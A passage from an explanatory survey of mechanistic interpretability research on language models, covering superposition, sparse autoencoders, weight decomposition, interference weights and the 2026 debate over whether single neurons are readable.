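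The methods would also have to change. Checking regions one by one fails after a few steps, and worst-case proofs get worse as more components add noise. ARC now wants algorithms that produce its estimates automatically, whether or not a person could follow the reasoning. It describes this programme as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

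## Breaking language models into parts: sparse dictionaries and weight decomposition

To reverse-engineer a language model, researchers first divide it into parts small enough to study one at a time. The architecture already divides it into neurons, attention heads and layers, but these rarely correspond to single functions.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* collects evidence that some attention heads, like many neurons, respond to several unrelated things. It also reports that layers are too coarse a unit, that some representations seem to extend over several layers, and that a single job can involve several heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. One of its heads mostly attends to the previous token, and other heads in the same layer do some of this too. When the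 researchers removed a single interaction between weights that run through all the heads, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head that had much of it.

Some researchers have recently revived the case for neurons, but most work since 2023 has looked for parts that cut across them.

### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition would explain why neurons are so mixed. In 2022, Anthropic researchers demonstrated it in a tiny network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then tries to restore it. Transformer Circuits Thread, the online journal of Anthropic's interpretability researchers, gives the equations as:

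```
h  = W x
x' = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)
```

Here x lists how strongly each feature is present, h is the compressed version, and Wᵀ is the table of weights W with its rows and columns swapped. Suppose there are three features, each present (1) or absent (0), and h has only two numbers. The network can give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees from the others:

```
d1 = (1, 0)     d2 = (-0.5, 0.87)     d3 = (-0.5, -0.87)
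```

To store several features, the network adds their directions. To read a feature, it multiplies h by that feature's direction, number by number, and adds up the results. Reading d1 from itself gives 1, but reading d2 from d1 gives −0.5. This unwanted reading is called interference. With b set to zero, ReLU removes it if only one feature is present, but not otherwise:

| Features present | h | Readings | After ReLU |
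|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Alternatively, the network could store two features perfectly and ignore the third. Which is better depends on the probability p that each feature is present. Ignoring a feature costs a squared error of 1 whenever it is present, or p on average. With overlapping directions, the error is 0.5 when exactly two features are present and 3 when all three are, so the average is

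```
3p²(1 - p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p²(1 + p)
```

If each feature is present 1% of the time, overlapping directions give an average error of 0.00015, compared with 0.01 for ignoring one feature. If each is present half the time, the errors are 0.56 and 0.50, so ignoring one is better. Superposition therefore works well for sparse (usually absent) features, and most things a language model has to represent are absent from any given sentence.

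A space with thousands of dimensions contains an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, so it can represent more features than it has dimensions, with little interference between them. Older statistical methods, such as principal component analysis, are not enough because they can find at most as many directions as there are dimensions.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which researchers train on activations recorded from the model. It rewrites each list of activations, a, as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

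```
f    = ReLU(E a + c)
â    = f1 d1 + f2 d2 + ... + fn dn
loss = |a - â|² + λ (f1 |d1| + ... + fn |dn|)
```

The encoder, with weights E and biases c, calculates how active each dictionary item is. The decoder multiplies each item's direction by its activity and adds the results to get the reconstruction, â. Many versions also add a constant. The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty that encourages most items to be inactive. The penalty includes the length of each direction because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the activities tiny and the directions long.

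Suppose the dictionary contains the three directions above, the encoder reads along the same directions with a bias of −0.1, and λ is 0.2. For the activations (0.9, 0.1), the three readings are 0.9, −0.36 and −0.54. After the bias and ReLU, only the first item is active, at 0.8, and the reconstruction is (0.8, 0). Two other descriptions come closer to the original activations but have a higher loss:

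| Description | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 × d1 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 × d1 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 0.96 × d1 + 0.12 × d2 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The best of the three descriptions understates the feature and leaves out the small remainder, so some error is built into the method. Later versions reduce the understatement, for instance by keeping a fixed number of the most active items instead of penalising activity.

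Researchers then look at the texts that activate each item and try to say what those texts have in common. In October 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken and colleagues, used this approach to extract what Anthropic's summary called "a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer". By 2024, Anthropic had trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its production models at the time, and OpenAI had trained one with 16 million for GPT-4. Researchers also developed transcoders, similar networks that predict a layer's output from its input, so they can be used to describe what the layer does as well as what it contains.

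Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders to investigate worrying behaviour in its models. *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that this is difficult in practice because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and many of them concern syntax or word choice. Anthropic's researchers tried averaging the model's activations over a whole conversational turn before training the dictionary. In one test, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active features in an ordinary dictionary concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active feature in the dictionary trained on averages concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

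### What "95% of the loss recovered" means

To find out how much a dictionary leaves out, researchers replace the model's activations with the reconstruction during a run and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. A common score, loss recovered, compares this damage with the damage from deleting the activations:

```
loss recovered = (L_deleted - L_dictionary) / (L_deleted - L_model)
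```

A score of 100% means the reconstruction does no damage, and 0% means it is no better than deletion. But deletion can damage a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

The figures that Bushnaq and colleagues give for their 67-million-parameter model show how large this effect can be. They divided up its weights, not its activations, but the same calculation applies. The model's loss is 2.71. After they removed everything that their method marked as unimportant for each input, the loss was 3.02 at the strictest setting. For a decomposition of a whole model, a natural equivalent of deletion is a model that guesses equally among all 50,277 tokens, which has a loss of 10.83. The loss recovered is then

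```
(10.83 - 3.02) / (10.83 - 2.71) = 96%
```

However, the original model had already reached a loss of 3.02 after 8% of its training. A model that scores 96% can therefore be only as good as one that stopped training very early. Models make most of their progress on this scale near the start of training, for example by learning which words are common, and the abilities researchers most want to explain come later.

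For this reason, some researchers report how much training computation a model would have needed to reach the same loss. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, replacing the activations at a single layer of GPT-4 with the 16-million-item dictionary's reconstructions raised the model's loss to that of a model trained with 10% as much computation.

Engels and colleagues found that a simple linear formula could predict much of the reconstruction error's direction and size from the original activations, so the dictionaries seem to miss something systematic. Researchers who trace circuits through a dictionary often add an "error node", which holds whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. This restores the model's output, but nobody can interpret the error node, and it may contain an important part of the computation.

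### Features that split or go missing

Making the dictionary larger reduces the error but causes another problem, called feature splitting, in which several narrow features replace a broad one. A small dictionary may have one item for cats, while a larger one has separate items for Siamese, Persian and Maine Coon cats. At the extreme, a dictionary with one item for every text in the training data would give excellent reconstructions without explaining anything. Splitting means that the size of the dictionary partly determines which features researchers find, though some researchers see it as harmless because people also use both broad and narrow categories.

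A related problem is feature absorption. An item might seem to represent words that begin with "e" but stay inactive for "elephant". This happens because training penalizes active items, and the item for "elephant" can also represent the word's first letter. Anyone relying on the first item to detect words that begin with "e" would miss some without realizing it.

A dictionary can also lack a feature. Dictionaries trained on ordinary web text generally have no feature that represents refusing harmful requests well, while those trained on conversations do. The list of features therefore depends on the texts researchers choose as well as on the model, although researchers had hoped the method would reveal the model's basic units.

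Some information takes more than one direction to represent. The network that learned clock addition stored each number as a point on a circle, which takes two dimensions, and language models seem to arrange the months of the year in a circle too. A dictionary can give each month its own item, but the list of items does not show that December is next to January. If the model uses the circle to count forward from one month to another, the dictionary leaves out the structure that the calculation depends on.

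Curves cause the same problem. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives the example of activations that lie along a single curve in a ten-dimensional space. A dictionary with 500 items might split the curve into 500 short segments, one per item. The reconstruction would be good, but researchers would see hundreds of separate features where there is one continuous quantity. The essay reports that sparse autoencoders do this to GPT-2 small's representation of position in the text.

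### Structure in the data and structure in the model

The essay's main argument is that activations depend on the inputs as well as the weights, so some patterns in them come from the data and may play no part in the model's computation. Suppose a model receives two numbers that always lie on a complicated curve but processes them separately. The curve will show up in the activations, and a researcher might mistake it for something the model has learned.

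Two neurons are enough to show how a dictionary can go wrong even when the model does use the information:

```
h1 = ReLU(x)
h2 = ReLU(-x)
y  = h1 + h2
```

This network computes the absolute value of x. The first neuron is active for positive numbers and the second for negative ones, so a sparse dictionary would have one item for each, and both would look readable. But the next step uses only the sum of their activations, and nothing in the activations alone shows this. The essay makes the same point with ten neurons that together approximate x². Only one direction in their ten-dimensional space affects the rest of the network, and a dictionary would probably not find it.

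Sparsity can also favour the wrong features. Suppose a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. Describing an object by colour and shape takes two active dictionary items, while a combined item such as "blue square" takes only one. A dictionary trained for sparsity will therefore have an item for each of the four combinations, which hides that the model treats colour and shape independently.

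If intervening on a feature changes the output as expected, the feature is probably more than a pattern in the data, but it may still be a combination of the model's own features or lie upstream of them. Different parts of a model may also divide up the same activations differently. For example, one might use the type of animal a sentence mentions and another the animal's size. No single dictionary would then be right for both parts.

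A more direct remedy is to use information about what the model does with its activations. Transcoders do this to some extent. Researchers at Apollo Research, several of whom later moved to the interpretability company Goodfire, have tried to do this fully by dividing up the weights themselves.

### Taking the weights apart

Weights can be written as a sum of simpler pieces. For the network with three features in two dimensions, the natural division is:

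```
[ 1  -0.5   -0.5  ]   [ 1  0  0 ]   [ 0  -0.5   0 ]   [ 0  0  -0.5  ]
[ 0   0.87  -0.87 ] = [ 0  0  0 ] + [ 0   0.87  0 ] + [ 0  0  -0.87 ]
```

If only the first feature is present, the first piece alone produces the right result, because the other pieces multiply zeros. Each piece is a rank-one matrix, a table that responds to one direction in the input and produces output along one direction.

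*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to find such pieces automatically. The pieces must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. The method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, estimates how much each piece contributes to the output for a given input. It then runs the network with only the k pieces that contribute most, and adjusts the pieces until the output matches that of the original network. But every piece was as large as the whole network, so the method required a lot of computation, and the results depended heavily on choosing the right k in advance.

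Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both problems. They used only rank-one pieces and trained a predictor to estimate how much each input needs each piece, on a scale g from 0 to 1. The method then sets the strength m of each piece at random between g and 1:

```
W'   = Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ        (m_c is random between g_c and 1)

loss = |W - Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ|²
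     + β × (change in output when W' replaces W)
     + γ × Σ_c (g_c)^p
```

Piece c reads the direction v_c and writes the direction u_c. The settings β, γ and p are positive. A piece that is fully needed for the input (g = 1) stays at full strength, while one that is not needed (g = 0) can have any strength from zero to full. The last term pushes g down, which trains the predictor to mark as many pieces as possible as unneeded, and the middle term penalizes it for marking one that matters.

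This is a stricter test than removing all the unneeded pieces together. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so the method has to count both as needed. The test also discourages splitting one general piece into many specialised ones, because the pieces for other inputs would switch on at random and spoil the output.

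Both 2025 papers used toy networks, for which the researchers mostly knew the right answer. In networks that squeeze 5 features into 2 dimensions or 40 into 10, they compared the pieces with the true columns of weights:

| Method | Network | Match in direction (1 is perfect) | Size relative to the true weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution-based | 5 in 2 | 0.998 | 0.89 |
| Attribution-based | 40 in 10 | 0.996 | 0.94 |
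| Stochastic | 5 in 2 | 1.000 | 0.99 |
| Stochastic | 40 in 10 | 1.000 | 1.01 |

A harder network computed 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, so each function had to use several neurons. Both methods split the neurons' input weights into 100 pieces, one for each function. For the output weights, the attribution-based method also found 100 pieces, while the stochastic method found what was effectively one large piece. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think the attribution-based result was wrong because of a poor choice of k, but they had not been sure beforehand which result to expect. It was therefore not obvious what counted as a separate mechanism, even in a network built for the purpose.

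### From toy networks to language models

The 2026 successor, which Bushnaq and colleagues applied to their 67-million-parameter language model, adds an adversary. This procedure searches for the most damaging strengths to give the supposedly unneeded pieces. Random sampling could easily miss these strengths. The method also penalizes pieces that many inputs need, to discourage pieces that combine unrelated jobs.

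The researchers divided the model's 24 main tables of weights into pieces, but not the tables that convert tokens to activations and back. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, and the method used about 10,000. At each position in a text, the model needed an average of 205. Many had recognisable roles, such as responding to forms of the verb "to be" or to the first character of an emoticon. When they varied the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of active items in transcoders grew roughly in line with the size of their dictionaries. This is good evidence that the method avoids feature splitting, at least in this model.

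It is less clear that the pieces are the model's real mechanisms. When the adversary took 20 steps to search for a damaging combination, the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions was 0.83. With 320 steps, it was 40. Some combinations of pieces that the method marks as unneeded can therefore wreck the output. Bushnaq and colleagues do not want complete robustness, because an adversary can always exploit tiny amounts of noise, but they say they do not know how much robustness is enough.

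In one example, the model gives a probability of 0.547 to the closing bracket ">" after "< u , v". A circuit of only 14 pieces made the right prediction with everything else switched off. Removing two of these pieces from the full model lowered the probability to 0.046, so those two clearly matter. But the circuit failed completely when the adversary chose the strengths of the other pieces. A circuit that passed this harder test for a similar prediction had 162 pieces. The 14-piece circuit identifies some of the main steps but omits much of what the model depends on.

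These circuits also show only how strongly one piece influences another, not the function that connects them, so nobody could compute the model's output from the diagram alone. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore say they have not yet explained the network's computation.

The post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* nevertheless called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". The first published attempt by another group had discouraging results. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied the method to one table of weights in each of three models, including Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion parameters) and Qwen-3-8B (about 8 billion). To measure how readable the pieces were, they gave a language model four texts that activate one piece and a fifth that activates a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It was right 20%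 of the time for Gemma and 22% for Qwen, compared with 20% for random guessing.

Cao and colleagues scored 62% and 57% with their own method, which ties each piece of the weights to a feature in a sparse dictionary of activations. It also trains the pieces to reproduce the output of the table they belong to, whereas the older method relies mainly on changes in the model's final output, many layers later. They used this method to divide all 72 tables in GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces. Some matched known steps in the circuit that completes sentences like the one about Anna and Tom, but others were too general. For example, one responded to the word after any name, although the circuit needs the word after a particular name.

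The comparison is limited because Cao and colleagues ran the older method themselves, and its inventors might find better settings for large models. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) also gives a reason not to rely on automatic readability scores alone. More importantly, the new method drops the requirement that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination, which was the main safeguard against invented mechanisms. It also relies on a dictionary of activations, which brings back the question of whether the features belong to the model or to the data. So far, researchers have applied the stricter method to a whole language model only at 67 million parameters, and have gone beyond that only by relaxing it.

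### Readable features with unreadable connections

Even with a perfect list of features, reading a model like a program would require understanding the connections between them. Superposition makes this harder. In the network with three features in two dimensions, multiplying the weights of the two layers gives a connection of −0.5 from the first feature to the second. The network is only meant to copy each feature, so this connection serves no purpose and exists only because three features share two dimensions. Researchers call such connections interference weights.

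Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for these weights in a real language model at Anthropic with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. They used a transcoder to divide its feedforward layer into 4,096 features, then calculated the direct connections among tokens, positions, features and outputs. All of these connections pass through a list of only 256 numbers, so almost everything has some connection to everything else. Written out in full, the 2.9 million parameters became about 331 million connections.

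For each of these connections, the researchers measured effectiveness (how much the connection changes the model's predictions) and helpfulness (how much the loss rises when they remove it). A connection with negative helpfulness makes the model worse.

The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the token "E" follows "IN". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" to any output favours "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Other parts of the model usually override it, so it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from "IN". Someone who read the weights from "IN" in order of size would start with this one and wrongly conclude that the model tends to predict "utions" after "IN".

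Large connections are sometimes informative. A feature for Chinese text has its strongest connections to pieces of Chinese characters, as one would expect. A feature that responds to line breaks in computer code is also easy to describe, but its connections are harder to read. Its largest positive inputs are misleading. They come from positions in the text, which suggests that the feature depends on where a token is, but a second set of inputs nearly cancels them. The connections that matter most are negative ones from other kinds of blank space, which stop the feature from responding to the wrong tokens.

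If most connections were useless, researchers could delete them and read the rest. Turner and colleagues tried this, starting with the least effective:

| Connections kept | Approximate number | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 |
| 1% | 3 million | Severe |

Most connections are therefore dispensable, but tens of millions remain, in a model with fewer than three million parameters. A better way of choosing which to keep would probably not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 connections, nearly half were helpful on average. Preserving 90% of the total helpfulness would require keeping about 2.4% of all connections, or 8 million, and this estimate does not account for the effects of removing many together.

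The exact proportions may differ in larger models, and this model was still improving when its training ended, but the cause is general. Earlier work at Anthropic found that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens, and Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between the pieces that weight decomposition finds. An earlier article in Transformer Circuits Thread suggested that analysing a whole model may depend on being able to ignore interference weights.

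Turner and colleagues think the best hope is a different set of features, since the same model's connections can be dense under one set and sparse under another. This has happened on a small scale with modular multiplication, where the weights looked simple only after researchers reordered the numbers.

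## The 2026 dispute over whether single neurons are already readable

Turner and colleagues hoped to find features whose connections are easier to read. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a network's own neurons are already readable, so researchers can study them directly instead of first training a sparse autoencoder. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. It attracted attention partly because he and Chris Olah had published some of the best-known examples of neurons that seemed to mix unrelated things, and he now thinks the two of them misread those neurons.

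Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability, so it benefits if customers believe models are readable. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But much of the evidence comes from models whose weights anyone can download, so other researchers can check it.

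The dispute involves three claims that are easy to confuse: that people can give most neurons an accurate short label, that only a few neurons matter for any one token, and that people can follow a model's whole computation from input to output. The first two could be true even if the third is false.

### Old evidence from an image model

InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now says it detects a V shape. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, from the Chinese technology site Leiphone, explains why he thinks researchers misread the neuron. They used to generate an artificial picture that activated a neuron as strongly as possible. The network had trained on many photographs of cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur tended to appear in these pictures even when the neuron was not specifically detecting animals.

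Cammarata kept the generated pictures closer to real images and also looked for what suppressed the neuron most. Pointed fox faces, flames and jets of water from a fireboat activated it, while balls, wheels and round faces suppressed it. The cats and cars alone would be weak support for the new label, because anyone who looks at two unrelated objects long enough can find something they share. The flames and water jets are better evidence because the old label gave no reason to expect them.

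The other famous example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata says that no later neuron reads that combination. In his new account, these neurons detect objects that face the camera and have two matching sides, which helps in recognising both cars and dogs. He knows of no other published circuit that shows superposition in this way.

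He also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep networks learn, without changing the size of the model or its training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% of those in the retrained version were. This shows that the difficulty was avoidable, at least in this model. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. In the smaller ones, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

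As a more extreme test, Cammarata reduced one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If networks mix unrelated features whenever they run out of neurons, these ten should have been unreadable. According to Leiphone, all ten were readable but broader than the original neurons. One, for instance, replaced ten neurons that had each detected curves at a different angle.

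This result is weaker evidence against the simplest version of superposition than it appears. Overlapping directions work well only for features that are usually absent, and this layer detects curves, which appear in almost every photograph. The theory would therefore predict little overlap there. Language models are a more important test because they have to store huge numbers of facts that rarely come up.

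### What "90% of neuron poles" means

In many current language models, a neuron calculates two weighted sums of its inputs, g and u, and combines them:

```
activation = u × g / (1 + e^(-g))
output     = activation × w
```

Here w is a list of numbers that stays fixed after training. The neuron adds its output to the residual stream, the running list of activations at each token position.

The sum g works like a gate. If g is 3, the fraction is 2.86, so the activation is 5.7 when u is 2 and −5.7 when u is −2. If g is −3, the fraction is −0.14, so the activation is small for either value of u. When the gate is open, the neuron can therefore add w in some contexts and subtract it in others. Each sign of the activation is called a pole, and the two poles of one neuron can serve different functions.

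In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters, Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and the researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. They found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure. The models, tools and scoring have all changed, so that figure is not directly comparable with the 90%.

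Cammarata uses the offshoots to explain most of the neurons that still seem to mix unrelated things. In what he calls recursive generalization, a neuron acquires new responses during training that grow out of earlier ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it responded to two unrelated things.

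A long enough chain of associations can connect almost anything, which makes this idea hard to test on a finished network. It is easier to test with copies saved at different points in training. If "do it yourself" had appeared before "diy", or without it, the explanation would be wrong for that neuron. Cammarata says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

The 90% estimate also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose it is active on 1,000 tokens. The strongest 60 concern the Titanic, the next 140 concern other voyages, and the rest concern old technology. A researcher who looks at the top 5% will find one job, while one who looks at the top 20% may find two. Researchers must also choose whether to count "ships and the technology of their time" as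 one job or several.

Mistakes in the tools can also make neurons seem less readable than they are. Some of the Titanic neuron's activations seemed unrelated because the tool considered only the preceding text, but they came just before the word "boat". When the researchers examined small samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata warns against treating any of these scores as precise.

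### Testing the labels

A label can sound convincing and still be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis of the time found that parts of its brain responded to the emotions in the pictures. Méloux and colleagues warn that many interpretability methods similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A label therefore needs to make predictions that could turn out to be false.

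*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, reported such tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents experimented on the model's neurons and wrote a description of each. A second language model, acting as a judge, then had to use each description in three ways.

The judge first had to say whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the passages where the neuron didn't fire were random text, which is a fairly easy test. If a neuron fires for Colorado, for example, the judge might do well with the vague label "American places", because most random passages mention none. Passages about Utah would be harder to rule out, because they fit that label too.

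An accuracy of 95% can also mean many false alarms when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in 1 of every 1,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, the judge will correctly identify 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires, but will also flag 4,995 where it doesn't. The label describes the right concept, but predictions based on it could not replace the neuron.

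The next test comes closer to replacing the neuron with its description. The researchers removed a neuron's activations, which made the model worse, then substituted values that the judge had predicted token by token from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could have repaired. The figure applies to strong activations, which influence the model most and are also the easiest to describe.

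Finally, the judge wrote new texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is impressive evidence that the labels are more than summaries of old examples, but it does not show that they are complete, because a text that activates a neuron very strongly may not reveal the neuron's other functions.

Tigges and colleagues also grouped each neuron's interactions with earlier and later neurons, and called each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, though the researchers say some neurons do have several meanings. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

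*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, provides independent support by examining what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps to produce the token "John" in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs seem unrelated, and an automatic description of them does not mention the name, but the neuron contributes the same thing both times. In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

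All these results depend on which texts researchers choose. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) argues that the main reason to reverse-engineer models is to anticipate unexpected behaviour, so labels should also work on unusual inputs. The post suggests testing labels on nonsense text, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

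The post includes no experiments, so it does not show that Goodfire's labels fail on such texts. But the concern is reasonable, and Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. A neuron's label could be accurate on millions of ordinary web pages and still omit what the neuron does during an attack on the model.

### How many neurons matter for each token

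Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its feedforward layers consists of many small networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The selected experts in a layer together have 4,096 neurons. When Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 neurons with the strongest activations, about 7.8%, and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

Tigges and colleagues call the effect modest. Under a scaling law with an illustrative exponent of 0.05, training with about 56% as much computing power would raise the loss by the same amount. The 92% of activations that the researchers removed contribute something, but the model clearly relies much more on the strong ones.

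Tigges and colleagues also did not alter the layer's shared expert, an additional expert that processes every token. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when the shared expert's neurons are included. If researchers rank all the neurons together, the model needs about 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss.

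The post's main contribution is repeating the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many.

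| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Reading 286,000 labels at five seconds each would take almost 400 hours for a single token, without looking at any connections. This is consistent with the labelling results, because a model can use many neurons that are each easy to describe. But a small percentage is a poor guide to how much a person would have to read.

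The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. For example, an expert for computer code would receive mostly code, so its neurons would have little else to respond to. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard statistical method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. This may not apply to the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

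An average over all kinds of text can also overstate how many neurons matter for one particular answer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, had already looked for the neurons behind specific predictions. They found that accounting for a prediction takes no more neurons than sparse autoencoder features, so neurons give a similarly compact description without a second network.

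### From labelled neurons to a whole computation

Arora and colleagues find circuits by using gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributes to an output. A gradient measures how much the output changes when an activation changes slightly. Suppose a score is 3 × h1 − 2 × h2, where the activations are h1 = 2 and h2 = 1. The gradient for h1 is 3, so h1 contributes 3 × 2 = 6, while h2 contributes −2. Real models are not this simple, so the contributions are estimates that researchers need to check with interventions.

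A circuit like this is direct evidence about how a model performs one task. A complete account would also have to cover attention layers, but Cammarata's and Tigges's percentages describe only neurons in feedforward layers. A person could understand all of those neurons without knowing why an attention head copied a particular name from an earlier paragraph.

Small errors in the labels also compound. If a chain of reasoning passes through 20 neurons and each label independently gives the right prediction 95% of the time, all 20 predictions will be right only about 36% of the time. Real networks may have backup routes that correct some of these errors, but those routes would also need explaining.

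Even if neurons have clear meanings, the residual stream that carries information between them may not. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects overlapping features in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons. Overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. If Linsefors is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons even though many of the connections between them are misleading, like those that Turner and colleagues found.

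Shone and Dunlap found that changing a few neurons seldom makes a model misstate a fact, because each fact is spread over many neurons. Most of those neurons represent related concepts, so a person can see what each contributes. But editing the fact, or proving that a model no longer contains it, requires finding the whole group and knowing how its neurons work together.

Most criticism of the essay concerns this step from neurons to whole models. According to Newsroom America's October 2026 summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. The companion paper has since added measurements, so "hunch" is now too dismissive of the claim about labels, but it still fairly describes any claim that readable neurons will lead to a readable model.

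Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Understanding has no agreed unit of measurement, so his figure is best read as a judgement about how much is missing. It and Cammarata's 90% can both be true. ARC could explain several neurons in its 432-parameter network but could not calculate the network's accuracy from its weights. By that standard, a list of accurate labels is only a small part of an explanation.

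Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and is now at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but said it does not significantly change the overall picture. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken his claims too far and says researchers still do not know how much combinations of neurons matter.

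## Testing the tools on networks built to a known or simpler design

Disputes like the one over neurons are hard to settle because nobody knows the correct account of how a language model works. Researchers can first test their methods on a system they already understand. If a method gives a wrong answer there, they have little reason to trust it on a language model.

### A microprocessor as a test case

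Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and other early home computers. The Visual6502 group had photographed the chip and mapped its 3,510 transistors (electronic switches) in enough detail to simulate each one. Jonas and Kording recorded the simulated chip as it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

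Engineers understand this processor completely, but none of the methods led to their description of how it works. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves numbers between small stores called registers or sends them to a unit that does arithmetic.

| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
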